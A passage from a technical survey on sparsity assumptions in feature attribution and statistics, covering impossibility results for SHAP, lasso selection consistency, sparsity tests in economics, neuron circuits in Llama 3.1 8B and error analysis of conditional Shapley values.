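- Complete: the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the gap between the prediction and the average output over a baseline distribution.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), the score of feature j is the same as if fⱼ were the whole model.

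SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose a user applies some rule to the scores to decide whether a small increase in feature j would raise or lower the model's output. Let a be the rule's lowest probability of being right across models whose output would rise, and b its lowest probability across models whose output would fall. By the theorem, a + b ≤ 1. Flipping a coin without using the scores achieves a + b = 1.

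The theorem requires that the baseline distribution include some values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second condition.

To see how the proof works, suppose feature j varies uniformly between 0 and 1, a patient has the value 0.5, and the user asks about values between 0.4 and 0.6. Within this range, model A outputs the feature's value x and model B outputs 1 − x, so both output 0.5 for the patient. Outside the range, each model can take whatever values make its average output between 0 and 1 equal 0.2. If neither model uses any other feature, linearity reduces the problem to feature j alone, and completeness fixes its attribution at 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The two models therefore have identical attributions,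 although A's output rises between 0.4 and 0.6 and B's falls. The same construction works for any attribution and any pair of local behaviours.

This is a worst-case result that may not reflect models in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the attribution at x = 1 and the slope had opposite signs 25% to 50% of the time.

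They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They tested whether attributions could identify the direction in which a feature affects the output and whether the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because they use only the model's behaviour near the input, and both questions concern that behaviour. On images, no method did much better than chance.

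Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then running the model as many times as needed to answer it. In their experiments, they found the true direction of an effect by running the model on 20 altered copies of each case. Anyone who can run the model could do the same without an attribution.

They also analysed how many runs it takes to detect whether a feature matters locally, meaning that changing it by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. The model is assumed to be L-Lipschitz, so its output changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. The analyst tries n random values of the feature within the range. The test never gives a false positive, and it misses a real effect with probability (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs detect an effect 92% of the time. If ten features can change together, it takes roughly 20,000 runs to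 exceed 90%, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

The limit on steepness is a structural assumption. Without it, the direct test could miss a narrow spike between the tested values. But the limit helps only the direct test, because the impossibility result still holds for models with limited steepness.

### When an explanation rules out possible models

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) require only that an explanation give the user information about the model's other predictions that the prediction itself does not.

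Suppose a user knows the model belongs to some class, such as decision trees. The prediction for one patient rules out every tree that would have given a different output, and the explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if the trees that remain after it can produce fewer patterns of predictions than before on some random samples of other patients. This requirement is weak, because even a slight restriction in a tiny region around the patient is enough.

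Marginal SHAP values fail this test for trees of unlimited depth. A patient's SHAP values depend only on the tree's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with that patient. If the features are continuous, other patients almost never share one. A deep enough tree can put each of them in its own tiny leaf, where the output can be anything without affecting the SHAP values.

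The result holds even for sums of trees that each use one feature. These models have no interactions, and SHAP recovers each feature's contribution at the patient's own value exactly. But if the function can jump arbitrarily often, we can't infer a feature's contribution at nearby values from its contribution at one value. Explaining predictions for more patients does not help, because the result holds for any finite number of explanations.

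SHAP becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the trees' depth. This is also a sparsity assumption, since each prediction of a tree with depth K depends on at most K features. Gradients become informative once the user knows limits on how steep the function is and how quickly its slope changes. A smooth function of 10,000 features can meet those limits even if every feature matters, so an explanation can be informative without sparsity.

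The negative results apply a demanding standard, under which an explanation is informative only if it rules out models with certainty. A user who considers very jagged trees improbable but not impossible might still learn something from SHAP values. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work and accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

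Some explanations are informative without any limit on complexity because they guarantee something about a whole region of inputs. A rule such as "every applicant with an income above $50,000 and no missed payments gets the loan" does this, provided that it has no exceptions. The feature sets that Refaeli and colleagues verify offer the same kind of guarantee. The nearest input with a different classification is also informative, since every closer input must have the same classification as the original, but practical search methods are seldom guaranteed to find it.

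### What remains of an assumption-free method

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions because methods rely on up to five choices: the value function, the reference input, the path between inputs, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. These choices affect the scores, but most of them specify which question is being asked, so they cannot be false in the way that "only five genes matter" can.

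An analyst who has specified the question and can run the model needs no assumption about sparsity. A computer can calculate marginal Shapley values exactly for 20 features and approximate them by sampling for 100 features. The scores are equally valid whether two features matter or all of them do. Conditional Shapley values also depend on how the features vary together, and estimating this from limited data requires smoothness or some other structure. Predicting how the model would treat other inputs requires further evaluations, a proven guarantee or a limit on the model's complexity.

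## What evidence can establish sparsity

An analyst who can run a model as often as needed can count how many features change its output. But researchers cannot rerun the process that produced the data. For example, a hospital with 200 patient records cannot repeat a patient's disease with one gene switched off. Researchers therefore infer whether the data are sparse, usually from the performance of a sparse model, the stability of the features it selects, or a statistical test.

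### Good prediction by a sparse model

As the cell-division example showed, five genes can predict survival well even if thousands of others carry the same information. *Bad estimation, good prediction* describes a general model of this kind. A few unobserved factors, such as the activity of biological pathways, drive both the outcome and the features:

y = β₁f₁ + … + βₘfₘ + noise

xⱼ = a₁ⱼf₁ + … + aₘⱼfₘ + noise

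Each extra noisy measurement adds a little information, so the best linear predictor can have a non-zero coefficient for every feature.

The paper illustrates this with two factors and six features. The factors vary independently between 0 and 20, and the outcome is f₁ + 0.1f₂ plus noise with variance 1. Three features measure f₁ and three measure f₂, each with an error variance of 1/16. The best coefficients are about 0.33 in absolute value for the first group and 0.03 for the second. None is zero, but using only one feature from each group raises the expected squared error only slightly, from about 1.02 to 1.06.

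In 100 simulations of this example, the lasso predicted new cases more accurately than the elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, but the elastic net's coefficients were closer to the true ones.

The lasso predicts well here because the sum of the absolute coefficients is small, even though there are many of them. If 1,000 features measured each factor instead of three, the coefficients would shrink to about 0.001 and 0.0001, and their absolute values would still add up to about 1.1. *Bad estimation, good prediction* proves that this sum stays bounded as the number of features grows, if the share of features that each factor influences doesn't shrink toward zero and the measurement noise stays within fixed limits.

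A sampling argument shows that a sparse predictor can approximate the full one when the absolute coefficients have a small sum. Suppose all features have variance one and the absolute coefficients add up to B. If we draw k features at random, with probabilities proportional to their absolute coefficients, and give each draw the weight B/k with the sign of its coefficient, the resulting sparse predictor equals the full one on average. The expected squared gap between them is at most B²/k. If B is 1, twenty draws give an expected squared gap of at most 0.05, whether there are a hundred features or a million. At least one set of draws must do as well as the average, so some sparse predictor comes at least this close to the full one.

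The lasso's own error also depends on B. With the usual penalty, its excess error is at most of the order of Bσ√(log(p)/n), however many coefficients are non-zero. With a penalty suited to strongly correlated features, the guarantee improves as features are added. In the paper's simulations, which used three factors, 100 observations and up to 10,000 features, the lasso's predictions also improved as features were added, but its coefficients moved further from the truth.

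Good prediction by a sparse model is stronger evidence of sparsity when the features are uncorrelated. Suppose 100 uncorrelated features with variance one each have a coefficient of 0.1. B is then 10, and any five of the features account for only 5% of the predictable variation. A five-feature model that captured nearly all of it would rule out this kind of density. But analysts rarely know how much variation is predictable, so they need to compare the sparse model with dense models on new data, as Giannone and colleagues did. When features are correlated, analysts can also delete the selected features and fit the model again. If the predictions are just as good, the deleted features were not the only ones that carried the information.

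### Selecting the same features repeatedly

When the lasso is run once, it may select a feature by chance. Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and keeps only the features selected in more than a set share of the runs. This is better evidence than a single fit because a useless feature that correlates with the noise in one half of the data often does not in another.

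However, the method can miss the most important information in the data. In *Cluster Stability Selection*, Faletto and Bien (2022) simulated 200 observations of 100 features. The outcome depended strongly on an unobserved variable Z and weakly on ten of the features. Another ten were close copies of Z, each with a correlation of 0.9, and the remaining 80 were noise. The lasso tends to select one copy per run, roughly at random, so each copy appears in only about a tenth of the runs. Many of the weak features ranked above the copies, although any copy would have been more useful for prediction than any weak feature.

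As with the gene signatures, an unstable list may only mean that features are interchangeable. Faletto and Bien therefore group correlated features and count the runs in which the lasso selects at least one member of each group. If a group passes the threshold, they use a weighted average of its members as a single feature. The analyst can then find that few groups matter even when no individual feature is selected consistently.

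Stability selection can also keep an irrelevant feature. In an example from Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, x₁ and x₂ are independent features with variance one, and the outcome is y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ plus noise. A third feature has no effect of its own but is a mixture of the other two:

x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e,

where e is independent noise with variance one. The covariance of x₃ with the outcome is 3.33, compared with 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. The lasso therefore selects x₃ first, and Zhao and Yu found that it never dropped x₃ as they relaxed the penalty, even with 1,000 observations.

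The lasso includes x₃ because using it makes the penalty smaller. One unit of x₃ replaces two thirds of a unit each of x₁ and x₂, so it adds 1 to the sum of absolute coefficients and removes 4/3. If the outcome were −2x₁ + 3x₂ instead, a unit of x₃ would still reduce the absolute coefficient on x₂ by two thirds, but it would increase the one on x₁ by the same amount. Nothing would then offset the 1 that x₃ adds to the sum, and with a suitable penalty the lasso would leave x₃ out.

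Zhao and Yu turned this into a general rule, the irrepresentable condition. Suppose s features are relevant, with true coefficients b₁, …, bₛ. Regress an irrelevant feature on them and call the resulting coefficients a₁, …, aₛ. The condition requires that

|a₁·sign(b₁) + … + aₛ·sign(bₛ)| < 1

for every irrelevant feature. In words, the relevant features must not be able to reproduce too much of an irrelevant one, once the signs of their effects are taken into account. The left-hand side is 4/3 in the first version of the example and 0 in the second. Apart from a technical detail, the lasso reliably finds the right features in large samples if and only if this condition holds. Otherwise, no amount of data and no choice of penalty guarantees the right answer. Stability selection does not solve this problem either, because the lasso would select x₃ in almost every half of a large dataset.

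Correlated features easily violate the condition. It always holds if every correlation between features is below 1/(2s − 1) in absolute value, where s is the number of relevant features, but that limit is 0.11 for five relevant features and 0.01 for fifty. Some data with stronger correlations also satisfy it, for instance when features form a sequence and their correlation declines steadily with distance. Zhao and Yu tested how often the condition holds by generating 1,000 random correlation patterns for each combination of total and relevant features. With 256 features in total, about 20% of the patterns met the condition when 32 features were relevant, and none did when 64 were.

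*Bad estimation, good prediction* cites work by Haohan Wang and colleagues, who found that the condition was often violated in three types of molecular data from three cancers, even when the true model was sparse. An analyst cannot check the condition directly without knowing which features are relevant. The condition is also only a rough guide when data are limited. *Numerical Characterization of Support Recovery in Sparse Regression with Correlated Design* (2021) found that it predicted the lasso's accuracy in finite samples only insofar as it tracked a more general measure of the selection problem's difficulty.

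Stable selection is good evidence that the selected features carry information that other features cannot easily replace. It is much weaker evidence that the unselected features have no effect, because a method that sets small coefficients to zero will do so in nearly every run.

### What a formal test can detect

A test of sparsity starts from the hypothesis that at most k coefficients are non-zero and rejects it if the data contradict it. Carpentier and Verzelen (2019), in *Optimal Sparsity Testing in Linear regression Model*, calculated how far from sparse a linear model with at least as many features as observations must be before any test can reliably detect that it is not sparse.

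One measure of sparsity is the distance from the true coefficients to the nearest set of coefficients with at most k non-zero values. The squared distance is the sum of the squares of all but the k largest coefficients in absolute value. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance one, this is also the variance that the smaller coefficients contribute to the outcome.

The table applies their formulas to 200 patients and 10,000 genes, with the hypothesis that at most five genes matter. The thresholds are in units of the noise variance σ² and hold only up to constant factors.

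| Departure from sparsity | What the analyst knows | Detectable squared distance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One extra gene | Genes are independent, noise level known | log(p)/n | 0.05 |
| Many extra genes | Genes are independent, noise level known | 1/√n + k·log(p)/n | 0.30 |
| Many extra genes | Neither correlations nor noise level known | √p/n | 0.50 |

Suppose the other 9,995 genes each have a coefficient of 0.003σ. The squares of these coefficients add up to 0.09σ², well below the thresholds for detecting many extra genes. Unless the constant factors in those thresholds are small, no test could reliably distinguish a model with 10,000 active genes from one with five. A test can therefore show at most that the remaining effects are small in combination, not that they are zero.

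The term k·log(p)/n is also the approximate error, in units of σ², of a sparse method that has to find k relevant features. As k approaches n/log p, about 22 in this example, that error becomes as large as the noise. The test then can't distinguish small leftover effects from mistakes in estimating the large ones, and Carpentier and Verzelen show that the testing problem becomes extremely difficult. It is impossible once k reaches n, because 200 genes can generally reproduce any set of outcomes for 200 patients exactly.

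Their best test for unknown correlations takes too long to compute in large problems. They also built a faster test, based on a variant of the lasso, that is almost as sensitive.

Sparsity is easier to test when there are fewer features than observations, because least squares then provides a benchmark that doesn't assume sparsity. Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, used this benchmark to develop two tests for a common problem in economics, estimating the effect of one variable, the treatment, on an outcome while adjusting for hundreds of other variables, called controls. Many economists use the lasso to choose a few controls, which assumes that a few are enough.

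One test compares the errors that the lasso and least squares leave on the data used to fit them. Least squares always leaves smaller errors because it fits some of the noise. With 1,000 observations, 500 controls and a noise variance of one, this overfitting lowers its sum of squared errors by about 500. If few controls matter, the lasso's sum should be larger by roughly this amount. Assuming that all observations influence the fit equally, the test here rejects sparsity at the 5% level when the gap exceeds about 537. A larger gap means that the lasso has missed real effects. Researchers can apply this test to the prediction of either the outcome or the treatment.

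The other test compares the two estimates of the treatment's effect, following an idea that the economist Jerry Hausman popularised in 1978. Least squares is valid even if many controls matter, while the sparse method is more precise if only a few do. This gain in precision limits how far apart the estimates should be if sparsity holds. If there are a fifth as many controls as observations and the noise is equally large for every observation, the sparse method can reduce the standard error by only about 11%, so the two estimates should usually differ by less than one standard error. Economists often report both estimates to show that a result is robust, but Kolesár and colleagues point out that a large difference is evidence against sparsity, not against least squares.

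They applied the tests to three published studies covering seven outcomes. One examined the effect of abortion on crime, another the effect of white soldiers' deaths in the Second World War on Black workers' access to semi-skilled jobs, and a third the relationship between moral values and voting for Donald Trump. The table shows the p-values, in percent, for the original choice of controls. Values below 5 count as evidence against sparsity.

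| Outcome | Comparison of estimates | Errors in predicting the outcome | Errors in predicting the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 81.7 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| Property crime | 82.6 | 12.0 | 28.8 |
| Murder | 21.0 | 43.3 | 0.4 |
| Black workers in semi-skilled jobs | <0.1 | <0.1 | 34.5 |
| Trump vote relative to earlier Republicans | 6.1 | 13.0 | 0.2 |
| Trump vote in 2016 | 94.6 | <0.1 | 0.1 |
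| Trump vote in primaries | 15.5 | 9.6 | <0.1 |

At least one test rejects sparsity for every outcome except property crime. Each of these six outcomes has a p-value of 0.4% or less, so running three tests per outcome does not alone explain the result. But most of the evidence is about predicting the treatment. The tests reject the claim that a few variables are enough to predict the outcome itself only for semi-skilled jobs and the 2016 vote.

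The high p-values are harder to interpret. Kolesár and colleagues proved that their tests rarely reject sparsity when it is true, at least in large samples, but they could not calculate how often the tests detect a lack of sparsity. The result for property crime may therefore mean that few controls matter, or that the tests were not sensitive enough to show that many do.

### The same data in other variables

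Suppose a regression uses indicators for 50 states, with one state left out as the reference. Each coefficient is the difference between another state and the reference. If 45 states have the same average outcome and the other five each have a different one, choosing one of the 45 as the reference gives five non-zero coefficients. Choosing one of the other five gives 49. Least squares makes the same predictions in both cases, but only the first coding is sparse.

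Kolesár and colleagues measured how much such choices matter in practice. They varied the reference categories and other redundant columns that the researchers had dropped, as well as the value that the researchers subtracted from a variable before squaring it or multiplying it by another. None of these changes affects the least-squares estimate of the treatment's effect. The sparse estimates, however, changed considerably:

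- In the crime study, there were about three trillion ways to drop the redundant columns. Across a random selection of these, the estimates varied by 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors, depending on the type of crime.
- In the study of Black workers, the estimated effect ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, a difference of more than two standard errors.
- In the voting study, changing the reference categories moved the estimates by a third to half of a standard error. Using indicators for random groups of categories moved them by more than 0.9 standard errors.
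- For violent crime and murder, changing the value that was subtracted could even reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

For five of the seven outcomes, at least one test rejected sparsity under every coding that Kolesár and colleagues tried, so a poor choice of coding is probably not the only problem there. They also surveyed 47 highly cited papers that used sparse methods and found that 76% did not state how the controls were coded.

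Principal components show the same dependence in a simple form. Principal components are uncorrelated combinations of the original features, ordered by how much they vary. For two positively correlated features with equal variance, they are

z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

If the outcome is x₁ + x₂, it depends on both features but only one component, since x₁ + x₂ = √2·z₁. If the outcome is x₁ alone, it depends on one feature but both components. If an outcome depends only on the average of 100 equally correlated genes, it has 100 equal coefficients when written in terms of genes and one non-zero coefficient when written in terms of components.

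For any linear model with at least one non-zero coefficient, some rotation of the features leaves exactly one non-zero coefficient, and another makes all the coefficients equal. Kolesár and colleagues proved that a rotation chosen at random almost never produces a sparse model, or even an approximately sparse one. With 50 features, the leading term of their formula is below 10⁻²¹. Researchers do not choose their variables by random rotation, but the result shows that sparsity in a particular set of variables needs an explanation. A geneticist might argue, for example, that a mutation acts through one gene. It is harder to explain why the effect of age should be sparse in yearly indicators, when a single indicator for people over 40 might describe it better.

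An analyst who chooses the variables after seeing the outcome can make anything look sparse. Barman, Bhattacharyya and Ghoshal (2016), in *Testing Sparsity over Known and Unknown Bases*, note that any single list of numbers has a one-term description if the list itself is allowed as a building block. Several lists can each have a one-term description in the same way if there are at least as many building blocks as lists. A claim that learned variables describe the data sparsely therefore means little unless it covers more cases than there are variables.

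When the building blocks are fixed in advance, Barman and colleagues can test whether a list of numbers is sparse from a small number of random measurements, each a weighted sum of the list's entries. Their test always accepts a list that k blocks describe exactly. But it is guaranteed to reject a list, with high probability, only if no combination of about k/ε² blocks comes within a distance ε of it. If ε is 0.1, that is roughly 100 times k blocks, up to a constant factor, so a list that needs 20 times as many blocks as claimed might pass.

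Kolesár and colleagues consider the coding of variables less important when the only goal is prediction, because an analyst can check the accuracy of any coding on new data. The analyst cannot check an estimate of a causal effect this way, or a list of the features that matter in the world. Two codings may predict equally well but produce different lists.

### Removing parts of a trained model

Ablation avoids many of these statistical difficulties because an analyst can intervene directly on a trained model, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did when they counted relevant source sentences. But the result describes the model and may not describe its training data.

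In 2021, Brandon Carter and colleagues reported that image classifiers could still identify small photographs confidently after losing 95% of the pixels, although people could see nothing meaningful in the rest. The remaining pixels were enough for the model to identify the object, but this does not show that only those pixels could identify it, or that the other pixels had no effect on the model's output, because the same photograph may contain many separate sets that are each enough. To find out whether a set is also necessary, an analyst has to remove it and keep everything else.

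Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ran the experiment in both directions on the internal parts of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They studied how the model matches a verb to its subject, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". The output was the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms. They looked for a small set of internal units, called a circuit, that accounts for this difference, and judged each circuit by two measures:

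- Faithfulness is the share of the difference that remains when every unit outside the circuit is fixed at its average value. The ideal is 1.
- Completeness is the share that remains when the units inside the circuit are fixed instead. Despite the name, the ideal is 0.

A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to the ideal on both measures. The model has about 460,000 such neurons at every position in the text, so the circuit is very sparse. The experiment used four simple sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of sentences per pattern to find the circuits and 40 others to test them. It left the model's attention layers running, so the 200 neurons do not perform the task on their own.

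The size of the circuit depended heavily on the representation. The neurons belong to MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which compute each neuron's activity and then mix these activities linearly into an output. When Arora and colleagues looked for circuits among the coordinates of this output instead of the neurons, the circuits had to be about 100 times larger, even though both representations describe the same computation. They suggest that neurons give sparser circuits because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons meaningful units in a way that individual output coordinates are not.

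Earlier researchers often assumed that neurons were a poor representation, and trained sparse autoencoders to replace them. These are additional networks that re-express a model's internal activity using many new variables, only a few of which are active at a time. Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits could be as small as circuits made from these variables when they ranked the units with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when it calculates the scores. When they used Integrated Gradients instead, the neuron circuits were somewhat larger. The size of a circuit found this way is an upper limit on how many units the model needs, because a better search might find a smaller one.

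Arora and colleagues also traced the circuit behind a model's answer to a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, with roles such as representing Texas or preparing to name a capital. Changing the activity of five of the six groups changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. That neuron's influence does not make the other 256 irrelevant.

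### What a claim of sparsity should report

A reader can judge a claim that "only a few features matter" if it states:

- whether it concerns the data, a trained model or a single prediction;
- which variables it counts, who chose them and when, and whether the result holds under other reasonable codings;
- how much predictive accuracy the omitted features could still add, and how large their combined effect would have to be for the analysis to detect it;
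- how a dense model performs on new data, and whether the method could have given a dense answer;
- how often the same features, or groups of interchangeable features, reappear in new samples;
- for an ablation, what replaced the removed parts, and what happened when the analyst removed the selected features and kept the rest.

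## What an imposed structure saves and what it distorts

An analyst who assumes a structure needs less data or fewer model runs, but gets a distorted explanation if the structure is false. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, work out this trade-off for conditional Shapley values, which fill in missing features according to how they vary with the known ones. Let v be the true conditional value function, v̂_N an estimate of it from N records, and v̂_∞ the result that the same method would reach with unlimited data. The error in the Shapley values φ is then

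φ(v̂_N) − φ(v) = [φ(v̂_N) − φ(v̂_∞)] + [φ(v̂_∞) − φ(v)].

The first bracket is the observation bias, which arises when N records are too few for the freedom that the method allows. The second is the structural bias, which arises when the method assumes something false. More data brings v̂_N closer to v̂_∞ and so reduces the observation bias. The structural bias doesn't depend on N, so only a better assumption can reduce it. (Statisticians usually call the underlying errors estimation error and approximation error.)

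### One example of each error

Suppose a model computes f = 10x₂, and its two features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. The model ignores x₁, so the Shapley value of x₁ should be 0. An analyst who does not know the distribution has 100 records, including an outlier with x₁ = 5 and x₂ = 1, for which the model predicts 10. To explain this prediction without assumptions, the analyst averages the model's output over all records that match the known features exactly:

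- v(∅) ≈ 0, the average over all 100 records;
- v({1}) = 10, because only the outlier has x₁ = 5;
- v({2}) = 10, because every record with x₂ = 1 has this output;
- v({1, 2}) = 10, the prediction itself.

The irrelevant feature x₁ adds 10 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets a score of about 5, half the prediction. The true value of v({1}) is 0, and the estimate would approach 0 with many records where x₁ = 5, so the whole error is observation bias.

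Counting similar records as matches would probably not help here, because the chance that any of the other 99 records has an x₁ above 4 is about 0.3%.

In the second example, x₁ is always 2x₂, as when two columns record the same price in different currencies. The formulas 10x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 19x₂ then both equal 21x₂. If an analyst assumes independence, each feature's score in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from its mean. With means of zero, the scores for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 are:

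| Formula | Assumption | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x₁ + x₂ | Independence | 20 | 1 |
| x₁ + 19x₂ | Independence | 2 | 19 |
| Either | True dependence | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Each feature's value can be inferred from the other's, so under the true dependence either one alone accounts for the full 21, and they share the credit equally. Unlimited data would not change the first two rows, so their error is structural bias, although the same scores are correct as marginal Shapley values.

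A false assumption of independence can be more accurate than an estimated correlation when data are scarce. Suppose f = x₂, and the two features are normally distributed with mean zero, variance one and correlation ρ. The conditional Shapley value of x₁ is ρx₁/2. Assuming independence sets it to 0, which is off by ρx₁/2. Estimating the correlation from N records gives a typical error of about x₁/(2√N). Assuming independence is therefore more accurate if the correlation is below about 0.1 with 100 records, or below about 0.01 with 10,000.

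### Both errors in real data

Zhao and colleagues looked for these errors in two boosted-tree models. One, trained on 15,379 records, predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 11 features, such as the time of day and the weather. The other, trained on 32,561 records, predicted whether an adult earned more than $50,000.

They first tested four simple ways of filling in missing features. All four ignore the known features, which can produce records such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of work experience. To estimate how often this happens, they trained a classifier to distinguish real records from artificial ones. They counted a filled-in record as unrealistic if the classifier's score for its being real was below 0.3.

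| Source of the missing values | Unrealistic records, bicycle data | Unrealistic records, income data |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random values | 87% | 90% |
| A different random record for each feature | 76% | 69% |
| Fixed baseline values | 67% | 76% |
| One random record for all missing features | 54% | 45% |

The rule behind marginal Shapley values (last row) did best, but about half of its records still looked unrealistic. These percentages depend on the classifier and the threshold. They are also only a warning sign of structural bias, which nobody can calculate without knowing the true distribution.

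The scores gave more direct evidence. The bicycle data contain both the temperature and the "feels like" temperature, which have a correlation of 0.99 and should get similar scores. Averaged across 100 predictions, all four rules and TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree models, gave the actual temperature a much higher score. In the income data, which listed weekly working time in both hours and minutes, these methods gave all the credit to hours.

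A more flexible method, which trains a second model to predict the output from any subset of features, gave the two temperatures similar scores. It also credited both hours and minutes, though unequally.

However, the flexible method needed far more data. Zhao and colleagues recalculated the scores with between 10 and 10,000 records and compared them with scores based on the full training set. The fixed baseline uses no data, so its scores never changed. The scores from the other three simple rules were stable by 1,000 records. On the income data, the flexible method's scores were still much further from their full-data values at 10,000 records.

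Zhao and colleagues also added a column of random noise whose values were near 0 in 99.9% of cases and near 10 in the rest. The two training sets would contain only about 15 and 33 of the rare values. When a case had one of them, the flexible method rated the noise column as highly important, much as in the outlier example.

An explanation method can also assume a particular family of distributions, which is less restrictive than assuming independence. In *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) found that such methods were generally the most accurate when the assumed family was right or nearly right. When the distribution is unknown, they recommend either a flexible generative model or a regression that resembles the model being explained.

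*Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021) compared two versions of a method that uses copulas to describe dependence between features. The version that assumed the correct parametric family was only slightly more accurate than the version that assumed none. The paper also warns that parametric assumptions rarely hold in real data.

### How many model runs a structure really saves

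Other structures reduce the number of model runs. Sampling already needs far fewer than the 2ⁿ runs of an exact calculation for n features, which proponents of these structures often use as the comparison. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) proves that on the order of n log n runs are enough for an accuracy guarantee, without assuming sparsity. For 100 features, that is about 460 runs, up to a constant factor. Its method, Leverage SHAP, had about half the error of an optimised version of KernelSHAP.

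Leverage SHAP's guarantee is strongest when the value function is nearly a sum of separate effects, though the method does not rely on this structure. If the function is exactly such a sum, the method recovers the Shapley values exactly once it has enough different subsets.

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, extend this idea to other structures. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so for any surrogate model g,

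φ(v) = φ(g) + φ(v − g).

They choose a g whose Shapley values are easy to calculate, such as a linear model or boosted trees, and estimate the second term by sampling. If they fit g to one part of the model runs and use another part for the correction, a false structure makes the scores noisier, but they are still right on average, however poor g is.

With boosted trees, the average error was up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. But the trees need enough runs to train on, so this version did worse than KernelSHAP when runs were few. Witter and colleagues note that ProxySPEX, which uses boosted trees without such a correction, does better than KernelSHAP with up to about five runs per feature, though its estimates need not converge to the true Shapley values as the number of runs grows. Relying on an uncorrected structure therefore makes most sense when model runs are very scarce.

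### Assuming that only nearby features interact

In the sentence "It is not heartwarming or entertaining", the effect of "not" depends mainly on the words just after it. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) build two methods on this kind of locality in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*. They place words on a line and pixels on a grid, and treat features within k steps of each other as neighbours.

L-Shapley ("local") applies the Shapley formula to a feature and its neighbours, with everything else masked. C-Shapley ("connected") saves more by considering only unbroken runs of words or connected groups of pixels. For d features, the number of model runs is:

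| Method | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 2ᵈ | 2ᵈ |
| L-Shapley | 2²ᵏ·d | 2^(4k²)·d |
| C-Shapley | Order of k²d | Depends on which patches are included |

For a 300-word review, L-Shapley needs 1,200 runs with k = 1. With k = 5, it needs about 307,000, while C-Shapley needs on the order of 7,500. For Leverage SHAP, n log n is about 1,700, so L-Shapley saves little even with the smallest neighbourhood. L-Shapley's main advantage is that it has no sampling noise.

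Chen and colleagues also prove an error bound for cases in which locality holds only approximately. They measure the dependence between two quantities a and b by the average absolute value of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))],

which is zero only if a and b are independent. Suppose that, given any of its relevant neighbours, a feature's dependence on everything farther away is at most ε, whether or not the outcome is known. The L-Shapley score then differs from the exact Shapley value by at most 4ε on average. For C-Shapley, the bound is 6ε if a similar condition holds for features that are not connected to each other.

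With ε = 0.05, the average error of L-Shapley is at most 0.2. Because the value function here is an expected log-probability, an error of 0.2 corresponds to a factor of about 1.2 in probability. The bound assumes that the value function accounts for how features vary together. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues replaced missing words with padding and missing pixels with an average brightness, so the results do not test the bound directly.

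They gave each method four model runs per feature, masked the highest-scoring features and measured how far the log-odds of the predicted class fell. The results depended on the model:

- On film reviews, L-Shapley with immediate neighbours did best. The network combined words in windows of three, so the assumption fitted it almost by design.
- On news articles, both methods outperformed KernelSHAP, LIME and a method that samples random feature orders.
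- On questions and answers from Yahoo, C-Shapley did best by a large margin with runs of up to four words, while L-Shapley did poorly with immediate neighbours. The model was an LSTM, a network that can carry information across a long text, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it used longer phrases.
- On small images, C-Shapley did best. They did not test L-Shapley, which would have needed about 16,000 runs per image.

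The locality assumption fails badly when distant features interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 if the first and last words of a 100-word text are both visible, and 0 otherwise. Those two words each have an exact Shapley value of 0.5. With a small neighbourhood, neither method shows the model both words together, so both give every word a score of 0.

Adding up the scores reveals this error. Exact Shapley values sum to the difference between the model's output with all features visible and its output with none, which is 1 here, but the local scores sum to 0. This check takes only two extra model runs, though it can miss errors that cancel out.

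### Assuming that higher-order effects fade

ContextCite needs few ablations because it assumes that few sentences matter. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) replace this assumption with "stability" in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*. Gunn (2026) introduced stability in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* to predict how a model would behave if some of its training data had been left out.

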